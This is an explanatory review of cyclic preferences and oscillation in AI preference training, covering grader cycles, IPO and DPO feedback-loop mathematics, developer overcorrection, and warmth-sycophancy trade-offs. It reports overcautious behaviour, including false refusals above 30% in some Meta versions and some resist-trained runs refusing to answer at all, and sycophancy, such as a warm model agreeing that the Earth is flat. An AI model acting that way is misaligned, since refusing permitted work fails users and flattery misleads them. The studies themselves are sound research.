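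### Cycles from noise and from attribute scores

Noise in near-ties also creates cycles. If someone guesses on all three pairs, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so the rate is 25%. People with a firm ranking can also seem to cycle by mistake. If they pick the answer they like less with probability q on each pair, the chance of an apparent cycle is q(1 − q).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how often people slip. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If every pair were equally hard, 68% agreement would imply a slip rate q of 0.2, and people with firm rankings would seem to cycle on 16% of triples. The real figure is probably lower, because the best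 and worst of three answers are easier to tell apart. The estimate also rests on only 75 comparisons. Still, a study that found cycles in 10% of people's triples would need to measure slips before concluding that anyone's preferences were cyclic.

More data removes false cycles. In *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament in which AI models played the party game Werewolf, samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full dataset contained none.

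Researchers have also built cycles deliberately. On four test sets of cyclic preferences, the general model of Zhang and colleagues predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. No person had expressed these preferences. They came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model scored answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Scores on one quality can't cycle, so a cycle appears only if different qualities decide different comparisons. Huang and colleagues also built their synthetic tests from UltraFeedback. These experiments show that the new models can learn cyclic preferences, but they aren't evidence that users have them.

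Cycles are easy to build in this way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) let measures such as accuracy, running time and output length "vote" on language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The search covered many combinations of measures and models, so it had many chances to find a cycle.

### Cycles in AI graders

Developers also train models on the judgments of AI graders, so a grader with cyclic preferences could affect a release even if users had none. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare the answers of four groups of three models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three newer graders on long answers.

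| Grader | Cyclic triples | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cyclic preferences is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The order of the answers changed at least one of its three judgments on more than 96% of the instructions, so it was hardly comparing the answers' quality. GPT-4-Turbo cycled most when the three models were about equally good, which is where noise would have the most effect. But it also cycled on some instructions where changing the order didn't change its choices, so order doesn't fully explain the cycles.

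These cycles mostly disappeared in the averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycle among 20 models. A developer who used this grader's average verdict to choose between those models would not have returned to one they had already rejected.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used repeated choices to separate cycles from noise. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one noisy ranking and prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than any single noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed. For example, OpenAI's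 GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues argue that a model often behaves like a mixture of several consistent rankings, as in the three-group example but within a single model. However, the violations also occurred for city populations, which have only one correct order, so some of them must be errors rather than the result of competing values.

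*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a grader to judge each quality separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them, so combining several qualities into one judgment can't be the only source of cycles.

### Cycles in people

The best evidence about people comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. Xing started with 57,477 votes, removed ties and rarely compared pairs, and kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The average was 2.5% in votes simulated from Bradley-Terry scores. Only about 0.8% of the simulations would reach 4.2%, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

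The effect is real but very small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using single scores loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a vote between two evenly matched models carries one bit. The cyclic share can also be nonzero without a Condorcet cycle. In the example with 60%, 60% and 88%, one model beats all the others, but the log-odds still don't cancel.

These votes compare whole models, which differ in knowledge and skill as well as style. They also pool many people and prompts. If one model is better at coding and another at poetry, and different pairs of models received different prompts, the totals could look cyclic even if every voter used the same standard. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where answers are hard to check. This fits Xing's theory that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but doesn't establish it. *Evaluating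 Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) had earlier analyzed 33,000 Arena conversations. It found some cycles with one voting method, while its other rankings mostly matched the site's own.

The moral dilemmas provide some evidence that people's votes mix several rankings. When Chawla and colleagues applied their method to human votes, they found the equivalent of between two and three equally common rankings. The three-group example requires this kind of disagreement, but these people were deciding whom a runaway car should hit, not which answer they liked better.

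Large preference datasets are less useful here than their size suggests. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human comparisons but give cycle rates only for the AI graders. Most of the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes counts as the preferred one. Each answer has a single vote total, so these comparisons can't contain a cycle, even if the voters' preferences did. Other developers remove cycles on purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles contradicting its human-checked data. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it would also hide real ones.

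*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The three-group example would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could write the same content in three styles, have people compare every pair, and repeat some comparisons to measure slips. With 2,500 independent votes on each pair, the standard error would be one percentage point, so even a cycle with 53% majorities would be detectable.

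## How training on a deployed model's own answers can cause oscillation

If users' preferences are cyclic, a developer who picks each release by vote will cycle from style to style. Training can cause the same cycling without anyone choosing between finished models, if each new version learns from comparisons of the current version's answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop oscillates and when it settles.

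The main case analyzed is identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons instead of building a reward model first. The analysis covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The model's policy is its probability of giving each answer, for example 40% for the friendly answer, 30% for the brief one and 30% for the thorough one.

### One round of training

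A round starts with sampling. A share λ of the answers comes from the deployed model (on-policy data), and the rest comes from a fixed source, such as an older model. People then compare the answers in pairs. If μ_j is the share of answer j in the sample and P_ij is the probability that people prefer i to j, answer i has the win rate

w_i = Σ_j P_ij μ_j

An answer's win rate depends on both the answer and the sample it is compared with, because a style does well when the sample contains many answers it beats.

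Training pushes the model toward answers with high win rates but penalizes it for moving away from a reference policy. The number β sets the strength of the push relative to the penalty. Some developers update the reference as their model improves, so the reference here follows the current model with weight α and a fixed model with weight 1 − α. The best policy under these rules has an exact formula, up to a constant that makes the shares add up to one:

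new share of i ∝ (current share of i)^α × (fixed reference share of i)^(1−α) × e^(β·w_i)

Suppose friendly answers beat brief ones, brief ones beat thorough ones and thorough ones beat friendly ones, each by 70% to 30%. The margin over an even split, a, is 0.2. The model currently gives friendly answers 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. All the sampled answers come from the deployed model (λ = 1), β is 4, α is 0.9, and the fixed reference assigns each style a probability of one third.

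The win rates are 50% for friendly answers, 48% for brief ones and 52% for thorough ones. Thorough answers do best because the sample has extra friendly answers for them to beat. After the update, the model gives friendly answers 39.2% of the time, brief ones 28.0% and thorough ones 32.8%. The table continues the calculation for 13 rounds and gives the average answer length, assuming friendly answers have 200 words, brief ones 100 and thorough ones 300.

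| Round | Friendly | Brief | Thorough | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 200 words |
| 4 | 31.1% | 28.8% | 40.1% | 211 words |
| 9 | 30.0% | 40.6% | 29.4% | 189 words |
| 13 | 40.8% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 198 words |

After 13 rounds the model is almost back where it started, and its answers have become longer, then shorter, then longer again. Nobody's preferences changed, and each update was the best response to the comparisons people had just made.

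### When the loop settles and when it doesn't

In this example the loop has a balance point at which the model gives each style a third of the time. All three win rates are then 50%, so training has no reason to change anything. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the balance point is unstable if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.81 + 0.21 = 1.02, so a small deviation grows and the policy keeps circling. If half of the sampled answers come from an older model that gives all three styles equally often, λ is 0.5 and the left side falls to 0.86, so a small deviation shrinks and the policy settles.

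With α = 1, the left side exceeds 1 however gentle the update is, so a loop whose reference is always the latest model never settles on a cycle. In game theory, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that learners of this general kind keep returning close to their starting point when they play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their learners adjust continuously, but when training happens in separate rounds, each round carries the policy a little farther out, so the swings grow.

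There is also a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, whatever people prefer. For K possible answers, it is enough that

α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1

This rule is very cautious. With three answers and α = 0.9, it requires βλ to be below 0.2. A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual preference matrix and allows βλ up to 0.58 for the 70–30 cycle, where instability begins only at about 3.8. The example with λ = 0.5 has βλ = 2, which is between 0.58 and 3.8, so the calculation shows that small deviations die out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that large ones do.

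Direct preference optimization (DPO), a more widely used method, has the same problem at lower settings. DPO fits Bradley-Terry scores, and one might expect this to prevent oscillation, since the best scores for an evenly sampled cycle are all equal. But the sample in the loop is rarely even. When friendly answers are common, the best-fitting scores put thorough answers on top, and when thorough answers become common, the scores favor brief ones. The instability condition becomes

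α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1

The factor of 16 arises because DPO fits log-odds, which change four times as fast as probabilities when a vote is nearly even. In the example, halving λ only lowers the left side to 1.66, so this fix works for IPO but not for DPO at the same β.

Developers can also change the training method. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that ends with an equal mixture of the models from all its rounds. In the example, a mixture over one full cycle would use each style close to a third of the time. But a company normally releases only one version, and its behavior depends on where in the cycle training stopped, so users need a guarantee about that last version rather than the average.

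Several training methods can converge even when preferences are cyclic. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a form of self-play in which the last version of the model converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of answers that no other answer beats on average. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last version also converges under a simple method equivalent to an online form of IPO, but it identifies a possible stability problem and adds a step to address it. Whether training oscillates therefore depends on the design of the loop, not on cyclic preferences alone.

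The evidence from real language models is less direct. *COMAL* (2024) compares the final checkpoints of several training methods. Its own method, which is designed to converge, beat repeated IPO in 54.5% of comparisons, and the paper attributes this to better stability. But repeated IPO still beat a single round of IPO in 58.8% of comparisons, which would be unlikely if the repeated training had gone badly wrong. Win rates between final checkpoints also can't show whether a policy was cycling during training.

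### How long a cycle takes

Chen, He and colleagues give no period for the oscillation, but it follows from their equations. Near the balance point, each round multiplies a small deviation by the complex number

α ± i·aβλ/√3

The size of this number is the factor by which the oscillation grows or shrinks each round, and its angle is how far through a cycle the policy moves each round. In the unstable example, the number is 0.9 ± 0.46i, with a size of 1.012 and an angle of 27 degrees, so a full cycle takes 360/27, or about 13 rounds, as in the table above. The next table gives the same calculation for other settings, all with a = 0.2.

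| α | β | λ | Left side of the IPO condition | Small deviation, per round | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 1.02 | Grows 1.2% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.86 | Shrinks 7% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.46 | Shrinks 32% | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.48 | Shrinks 31% | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | Grows 15% | 4 |

A cycle near the balance point takes at least four rounds. Since α can't be negative, the angle can't exceed 90 degrees, a quarter of a turn. A trait such as length therefore moves in the same direction for at least two rounds before reversing.

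Far from the balance point, the cycle can be shorter. Suppose α = 0, λ = 1 and β = 40, and the current model gives only friendly answers. Thorough answers then have a win rate of 70%, friendly ones 50% and brief ones 30%. The update multiplies the differences between these win rates by 40 in the exponent, so the next model gives thorough answers 99.97% of the time. The model after that gives almost only brief answers, and the third gives almost only friendly ones again. The cycle therefore repeats every three rounds when updates are very strong and there is no memory of the previous model.

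Even this cycle doesn't alternate strictly for long. With the lengths used above, successive models average about 200, 300, 100, 200 and 300 words, so length rises, falls, rises and then rises again. A trait that kept alternating for longer would need another explanation, at least if each of the three styles keeps its own fixed length.

### Why two answers never oscillate

With only two possible answers, the loop can't reverse even once. This is another consequence of the update rule, and the proof is short. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 1/2 + a, and the sample contains the two answers in any shares μ_A and μ_B. The difference between their win rates is

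w_A − w_B = [μ_A/2 + (1/2 + a)μ_B] − [(1/2 − a)μ_A + μ_B/2] = a(μ_A + μ_B) = a

The sample has dropped out. Now let x be the logarithm of A's share divided by B's, and let r be the same quantity for the fixed reference. Taking logarithms in the update rule gives

x_(t+1) = αx_t + (1 − α)r + βa

Subtracting this equation from the one for the following round gives

x_(t+2) − x_(t+1) = α(x_(t+1) − x_t)

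Since α is never negative, successive changes can't have opposite signs, so the model moves steadily toward a final level or stops. The same is true of DPO, because with two answers its fitted scores reproduce the actual preference whatever the sample.

This loop therefore could not make a model stricter and then more permissive if the model could only refuse or comply. That reversal requires at least a third kind of answer, such as a partial answer with a warning. With three kinds, the direction can reverse once even if people rank them consistently. It can keep reversing if people prefer the first kind to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A change in people's preferences could also reverse the direction, but the cause would then be that change rather than the loop.

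### Consistent preferences lead to one dominant answer

The two-answer equation also gives the final level, r + βa/(1 − α). Suppose the fixed reference gives both answers equally often, people prefer A by 70% to 30%, and β is 4. With α = 0, the model ends up giving A 69% of the time, close to the share of people who prefer it. With α = 0.5, it gives A 83% of the time. With α = 0.9, it gives A 99.97% of the time, so the 30% of people who prefer B almost never get it. If α = 1, B disappears in the long run.

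Chen, He and colleagues prove a similar result for longer lists of answers when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that people can rank the answers and prefer a higher answer over a lower one at least as strongly as they prefer any answer in that range over the next one down. If α = 1 and some of the sampled answers come from the fixed source, the top answer ends up with all the probability. If α is below 1, the other answers keep some probability, but the top one can still come close to 100% when updates are strong. The paper lists more on-policy data among the causes of this collapse, but in its experiments the final policies were slightly more varied when λ was higher.

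A single reversal can occur on the way to collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer the best of three answers to the middle one, 70% prefer the middle one to the worst, and 85% prefer the best to the worst. The model starts out giving the worst answer 90% of the time, the middle one 9% and the best 1%. With α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 4, the middle answer's share rises to 37% in three rounds, because it beats the worst answer, which dominates the sample. The best answer then overtakes it, and by the fifth round the middle answer's share has fallen to 21%. If only the middle answer has emoji, emoji use rises and then falls permanently. One reversal is therefore no evidence of cyclic preferences, even when a model trains on its own answers.

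Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this kind of loop on real language models. They gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained it repeatedly with DPO to favor its latest answers over those of the original model. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait mostly grew stronger or held steady, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow, and in the one exception it stopped growing after the second cycle.

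These two designs correspond to α = 1 and α = 0, since the reference was always the model that started the cycle. The two-answer equation predicts the difference. With α = 1, each round adds βa to x without limit, while with α = 0 the model reaches its final level in one round. But the experiment couldn't have produced an oscillation, because Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers.

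Length also tends to drift in one direction. *AIPO* (2024) reports that more rounds of training on fresh answers improved performance but made answers excessively long. A developer who noticed this would presumably step in, so the reversal would come from the developer's decision rather than from the training loop.

Noise can make a training loop reverse direction even when preferences are not cyclic. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how noisy comparisons could distort one model, which then becomes the next reference. The error carries over and can make performance go up and down. In the two-answer equation, noise adds a random amount to x in each round. With α = 0, x scatters around a constant level, and with α = 1 it follows a random walk with drift. Apart from the drift, these are the same two random processes that make unconnected releases appear to alternate.

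### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen, He and colleagues tested their theory on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 answers that people had rated separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers kept prompts with at least four answers, chose four at random for each, and built 7,497 preference matrices.

For each pair of answers, the researchers drew one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference between the two scores into a probability of winning. Correctness might decide one pair and verbosity the next. This produced 118 cyclic matrices, 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and 2,455 that were neither, which the researchers left out.

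They ran the IPO loop for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from equal shares. On the cyclic matrices, the average swing grew with α and with βλ. The matrices varied widely, and some settled at settings where others kept circling. On the strongly transitive matrices, the loop used a single answer almost all the time at high settings. The DPO loop gave similar results, except that α made little difference to the size of its swings.

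The paper illustrates the cyclic case with one matrix. It reports that the loop oscillates without converging at α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, and again at α = 0.45 and βλ = 8. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4, because under the paper's equations small deviations would shrink by at least 9% per round at 0.4 but grow at 4.

The simulations support the mathematics, but they don't show that people's preferences make a model oscillate. They applied the update rule to lists of four numbers, without using a language model. The raters also never compared the answers with each other, and the cycles came from switching between qualities, as in the earlier tests built from UltraFeedback. The method counts a higher verbosity score as a win, although many users want shorter answers. Even so, only 1.6% of the 7,497 matrices were cyclic.

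### How well the loop matches real releases

Companies don't publish α, β or λ for their models, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a release history. OpenAI does use some on-policy data, since the April 2025 update of GPT-4o included a reward based on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The equations still allow an indirect check, because settings strong enough to sustain a cycle must also have a strong effect on ordinary preferences of the same size. With α = 0, an IPO loop can only be unstable if it would also make a model give the preferred of two answers at least 85% of the time, starting from a reference model that gives each answer half the time. With α = 0.9, the minimum is 99.9%.

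Deployed models have lopsided habits, such as apologizing in almost every refusal in early 2024. These habits don't show that developers used an unstable training loop, because a model can also learn a fixed habit by imitating examples. If a model still gave varied answers to questions on which users disagree, that would be better evidence about the loop, because it would suggest that the updates were too weak to sustain an oscillation.

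The theory also follows a single prompt, while a release answers millions. If each prompt had its own cycle, the swings would mostly cancel out. Chen, He and colleagues saw this when they estimated each probability in a cyclic matrix from only five simulated comparisons. Repeated estimates of the same matrix produced cycles with different timing, so averaging them hid the strong oscillations. If 1.6% of prompts had cyclic preferences and the length of all those answers doubled at the same time, average length would rise by only 1.6%. The measured increase from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant on health questions was 11%. The loop could explain changes of that size only if users had cyclic preferences about style that held across most prompts.

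There have also been few releases. Between March 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced or made 17 changes to ChatGPT's everyday models that related to tone or length or replaced the model. If each were one round, the example with a 13-round cycle would have completed little more than one cycle. The oscillation would also have been hard to see. A loop just past the point of instability, like this one, would look stable for longer than any chatbot has existed, because deviations grow by only 1.2% per round and one of one percentage point would take about 200 rounds to reach ten.

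But a developer may run many rounds of collecting answers, comparing them and updating the model before each release, so that users see only every sixth or tenth version. The cycle can then appear shorter or longer than it is. In the 13-round example, the share of friendly answers is 40% at the start, 27% after six rounds and 39% after twelve. With a release every six rounds, users would see the model become cooler and then warmer, reversing direction at every release. With a release every 13 rounds, successive releases would look nearly identical, and the cycle would seem to take more than 50 releases. If the number of rounds between releases varied, the releases would follow no regular pattern.

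The minimum of three or four rounds is therefore of little use for testing release histories. Strict alternation over many releases would rule out a simple loop with one round per release, but not a loop with several rounds per release. To use the period as evidence, a researcher would need to know how many rounds went into each release, which only the developer knows.

A developer who starts each release from a new base model, with a fixed reference, interrupts the loop. This keeps α close to 0 between releases, even if α is high within each one, and makes the condition for instability harder to meet. But a stable loop can still reverse after a disturbance. With α = 0, β = 6 and λ = 1, suppose a new base model gives friendly answers ten percentage points more often than the balance point. After two rounds the share is almost five points below balance, and after four it is about two points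 above. Each new base model could set off a series of shrinking reversals like this, so a few reversals that then stop would also be consistent with cyclic preferences.

The update rule leaves out the decisions people make between rounds. *The Alignment Game* (2025) adds some of these decisions to a similar loop. In each round, the owner selects some of the model's answers for training, and the public then selects from the updated model's answers. Each side selects by its own reward, so the two can push the model toward different answers. Real developers also rewrite their guidelines, change the mix of data and withdraw models.

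The most detailed public record of such a process is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Conversations with each deployed version supplied much of the training data for the next. Meta had good reason to use recent conversations, because in a test that started from the same checkpoint, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised engagement per active user by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions.

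The process has most of the parts of the theoretical loop. In reinforcement learning, the reference policy was a moving average of the initial checkpoint and later ones, which resembles an α between 0 and 1. But each version was trained from Llama 3.1 instead of the last release, and the answers annotators compared came from a pool of models and from rewrites, not only from the last release.

Several traits reversed direction across versions. On Meta's internal test conversations, false refusals peaked at more than 30% in versions 5 and 6 and later settled at around 20%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 and then fell, but average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens. Meta filtered its comparisons by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward either for its own sake, though this evidently didn't prevent the jump in emoji.

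The emoji reversal can be explained without cyclic preferences. Nie and colleagues report that staff noticed excess emojis and a drop in engagement in version 12, then changed the annotation guidelines and the data for the next three versions. They also found that training had pushed version 12 too far. Its reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. Meta then capped such win rates at 65%. In the theory's terms, this cap limits β, which would also have damped a cycle had there been one.

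Meta's reward models provide a little evidence against strong cycles. Each new model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, and the December 2024 model predicted September's choices between ready-made answers correctly 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the September model. If the preferences had been strongly cyclic, comparisons from different stages would have favored conflicting scores, and the later model should have done worse on the older comparisons. This test is weak because the batches contained different conversations, and a large network can learn a separate ranking for each kind of conversation.

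## Overcorrection and delayed feedback

A trait can also keep reversing on a single scale, even without cyclic preferences, if the developer overcorrects. An overcorrection is a fix large enough to push the behavior past its target, so the next release needs a fix in the opposite direction.

Let d be a release's distance from the target, such as how many points too warm it is. If each new release removes g times the distance the developer observed, then

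next d = (1 − g) × d

Engineers call g the gain. The table shows what happens after a release that is 10 points too warm. Negative numbers mean the model is too cool.

| Release | g = 0.5 | g = 1.6 | g = 2.2 | g = 0.64, one release late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −6 | −12 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −2.2 | −17.3 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 20.7 | −5.1 |
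| 5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −24.9 | −3.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −35.8 | 2.1 |

With a gain below 1, successive releases approach the target from one side. Between 1 and 2, each release lands on the opposite side of the target from the last one, but closer to it. Above 2, each miss is larger than the one before.

In the last column the fix arrives one release late, because the developer had to start building the next version before complaints about the current one came in. The equation becomes

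next d = d − g × (previous d)

A gain of 0.64 would be harmless without the delay. With the delay, release 2 removes most of the excess warmth, and release 3 then responds to complaints about release 1 and removes the same amount again. Warmth oscillates with a period of about seven releases, and the swings shrink by a fifth with each release. With a one-release delay, any gain above 0.25 causes overshooting, and a gain above 1 makes the swings grow.

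Developers can shorten the delay by changing the system prompt instead of the weights, as Anthropic may have done with the instruction against flattery in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt.

Errors in the observed distance keep the swings from dying out. If these errors are random and there is no delay, the model's average squared distance from the target settles at g/(2 − g) times the average squared error. This multiplier is 1/3 at g = 0.5, 1 at g = 1 and 4 at g = 1.6. A developer with noisy feedback should therefore correct only part of the observed distance.

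### Why a developer might overshoot

Complaints come mostly from users who disliked the last release. Suppose users' ideal levels of warmth are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with an average of 5, and users complain when a release is more than 3 points from their ideal. A release at 7 draws complaints only from users with ideals below 4, who find it too warm. Their average ideal is 2, so if the developer gives them what they want on average, the next release is at 2. Now the complaints come only from users with ideals above 5, whose average is 7.5. The releases that follow are at 7.5, 2.25 and 7.6, and the swings never die out.

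Everyone in this example has one fixed ideal, so majority preferences can't be cyclic. The developer has a gain of 2.5 near the target because it listens to an unrepresentative group. An A/B test would have caught the first mistake, since 55% of all users prefer the release at 7 to the one at 2.

The developer may also lack a good measure of the target. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". If complaints make a release seem 60% farther from the target than it is, a developer who tries to remove all of the apparent distance has a gain of 1.6.

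Reversals can occur even if every fix is the right size, because changing one trait can change another. Suppose a model is 4 points too cold but flatters users the right amount, and changing either trait moves the other by half as much in the same direction. Adding 4 points of warmth makes the model 2 points too flattering. Removing that flattery makes it 1 point too cold. As the fixes continue, warmth keeps rising and falling in smaller and smaller steps. If the two traits always moved by the same amount, the steps wouldn't shrink.

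### Warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth affects other traits in this way. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten conversations.

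The researchers asked the original and the warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

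The difference was larger when the user was sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always do harm. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

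Warmth training also shortened the models' answers, from an average of 877 characters to 734. A developer who made a model warmer and then cooler might therefore unintentionally reverse its answer length too. The shorter answers explain little of the loss of accuracy, because the average rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In a later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is to blame. They repeated the experiment with 15,870 conversations and three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was also in the first study. They added a version trained on ChatGPT's original answers with no change of tone, and it often did as badly as the warm one. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points with either kind of training. They conclude that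 the main problem is a mismatch between long chats and short factual tests.

Their sycophancy results are inconclusive because the models initially gave non-sycophantic answers only 4% to 6% of the time and could hardly get worse. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely, and most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, warm training still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. Training that used warmth only for emotional support led to higher scores in every case. So warmth seems to have some effect of its own, at least on honesty under pressure.

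If warmth itself causes the errors, making the next release cooler should restore accuracy. If the errors come from fine-tuning on mismatched data, using another round of such fine-tuning to make the model cooler could reduce accuracy further.

Studies also disagree about whether warmth training makes models less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. They suspected the training data, so they tried training on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming things down. If the data is at fault, developers may be able to add warmth without making models easier to jailbreak.

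Developers of deployed models face the same trade-off. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back on users, found in testing that this could feel "excessive", and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When Anthropic had both models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

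But in long simulated conversations, both models scored at least 70% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. On this test, the reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 did not bring sycophancy back to its old level. Haiku and Opus are also separate products, so users of either one would not have seen this reversal.

### When models stop accepting corrections

A sycophancy rate can't fall below zero, so it can't show an overcorrection. After adding training data on personal guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. If the target is zero, that is a gain of 0.5, which looks like a smooth approach to the target. But Opus 4.7 could still have become worse at accepting a fair point from the user, and detecting that takes a separate test.

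Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, ran such a test on three small models. They took 1,000 questions the models had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the correct answer while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions, while models prompted to reason step by step accepted 61% to 75%. The study gives no figure for the untrained models.

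The fine-tuned models were also still sycophantic. When users suggested wrong answers, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 49% to 7%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 20%. The training fell well short of its goal on this measure and made the other worse. More of the same training would probably have made the model more stubborn.

The effect was larger in Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal's *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 70B only on dialogues where it should resist persuasion, only on dialogues where it should accept it, or on a balanced mixture of both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

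| Training | Adopts misinformation | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 55% | 62% |
| Resist only | 15% | 51% | 14% |
| Accept only | 86% | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 23% | 80% | 69% |

A developer who trained on the resist-only dataset after complaints about sycophancy, and then on the accept-only dataset after complaints about stubbornness, would probably cause a large reversal in the model's behavior. The balanced training avoided this problem because it taught the model when to change its answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the model mostly switched when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own. The resist-only results are averages over runs that varied widely, and some of those runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

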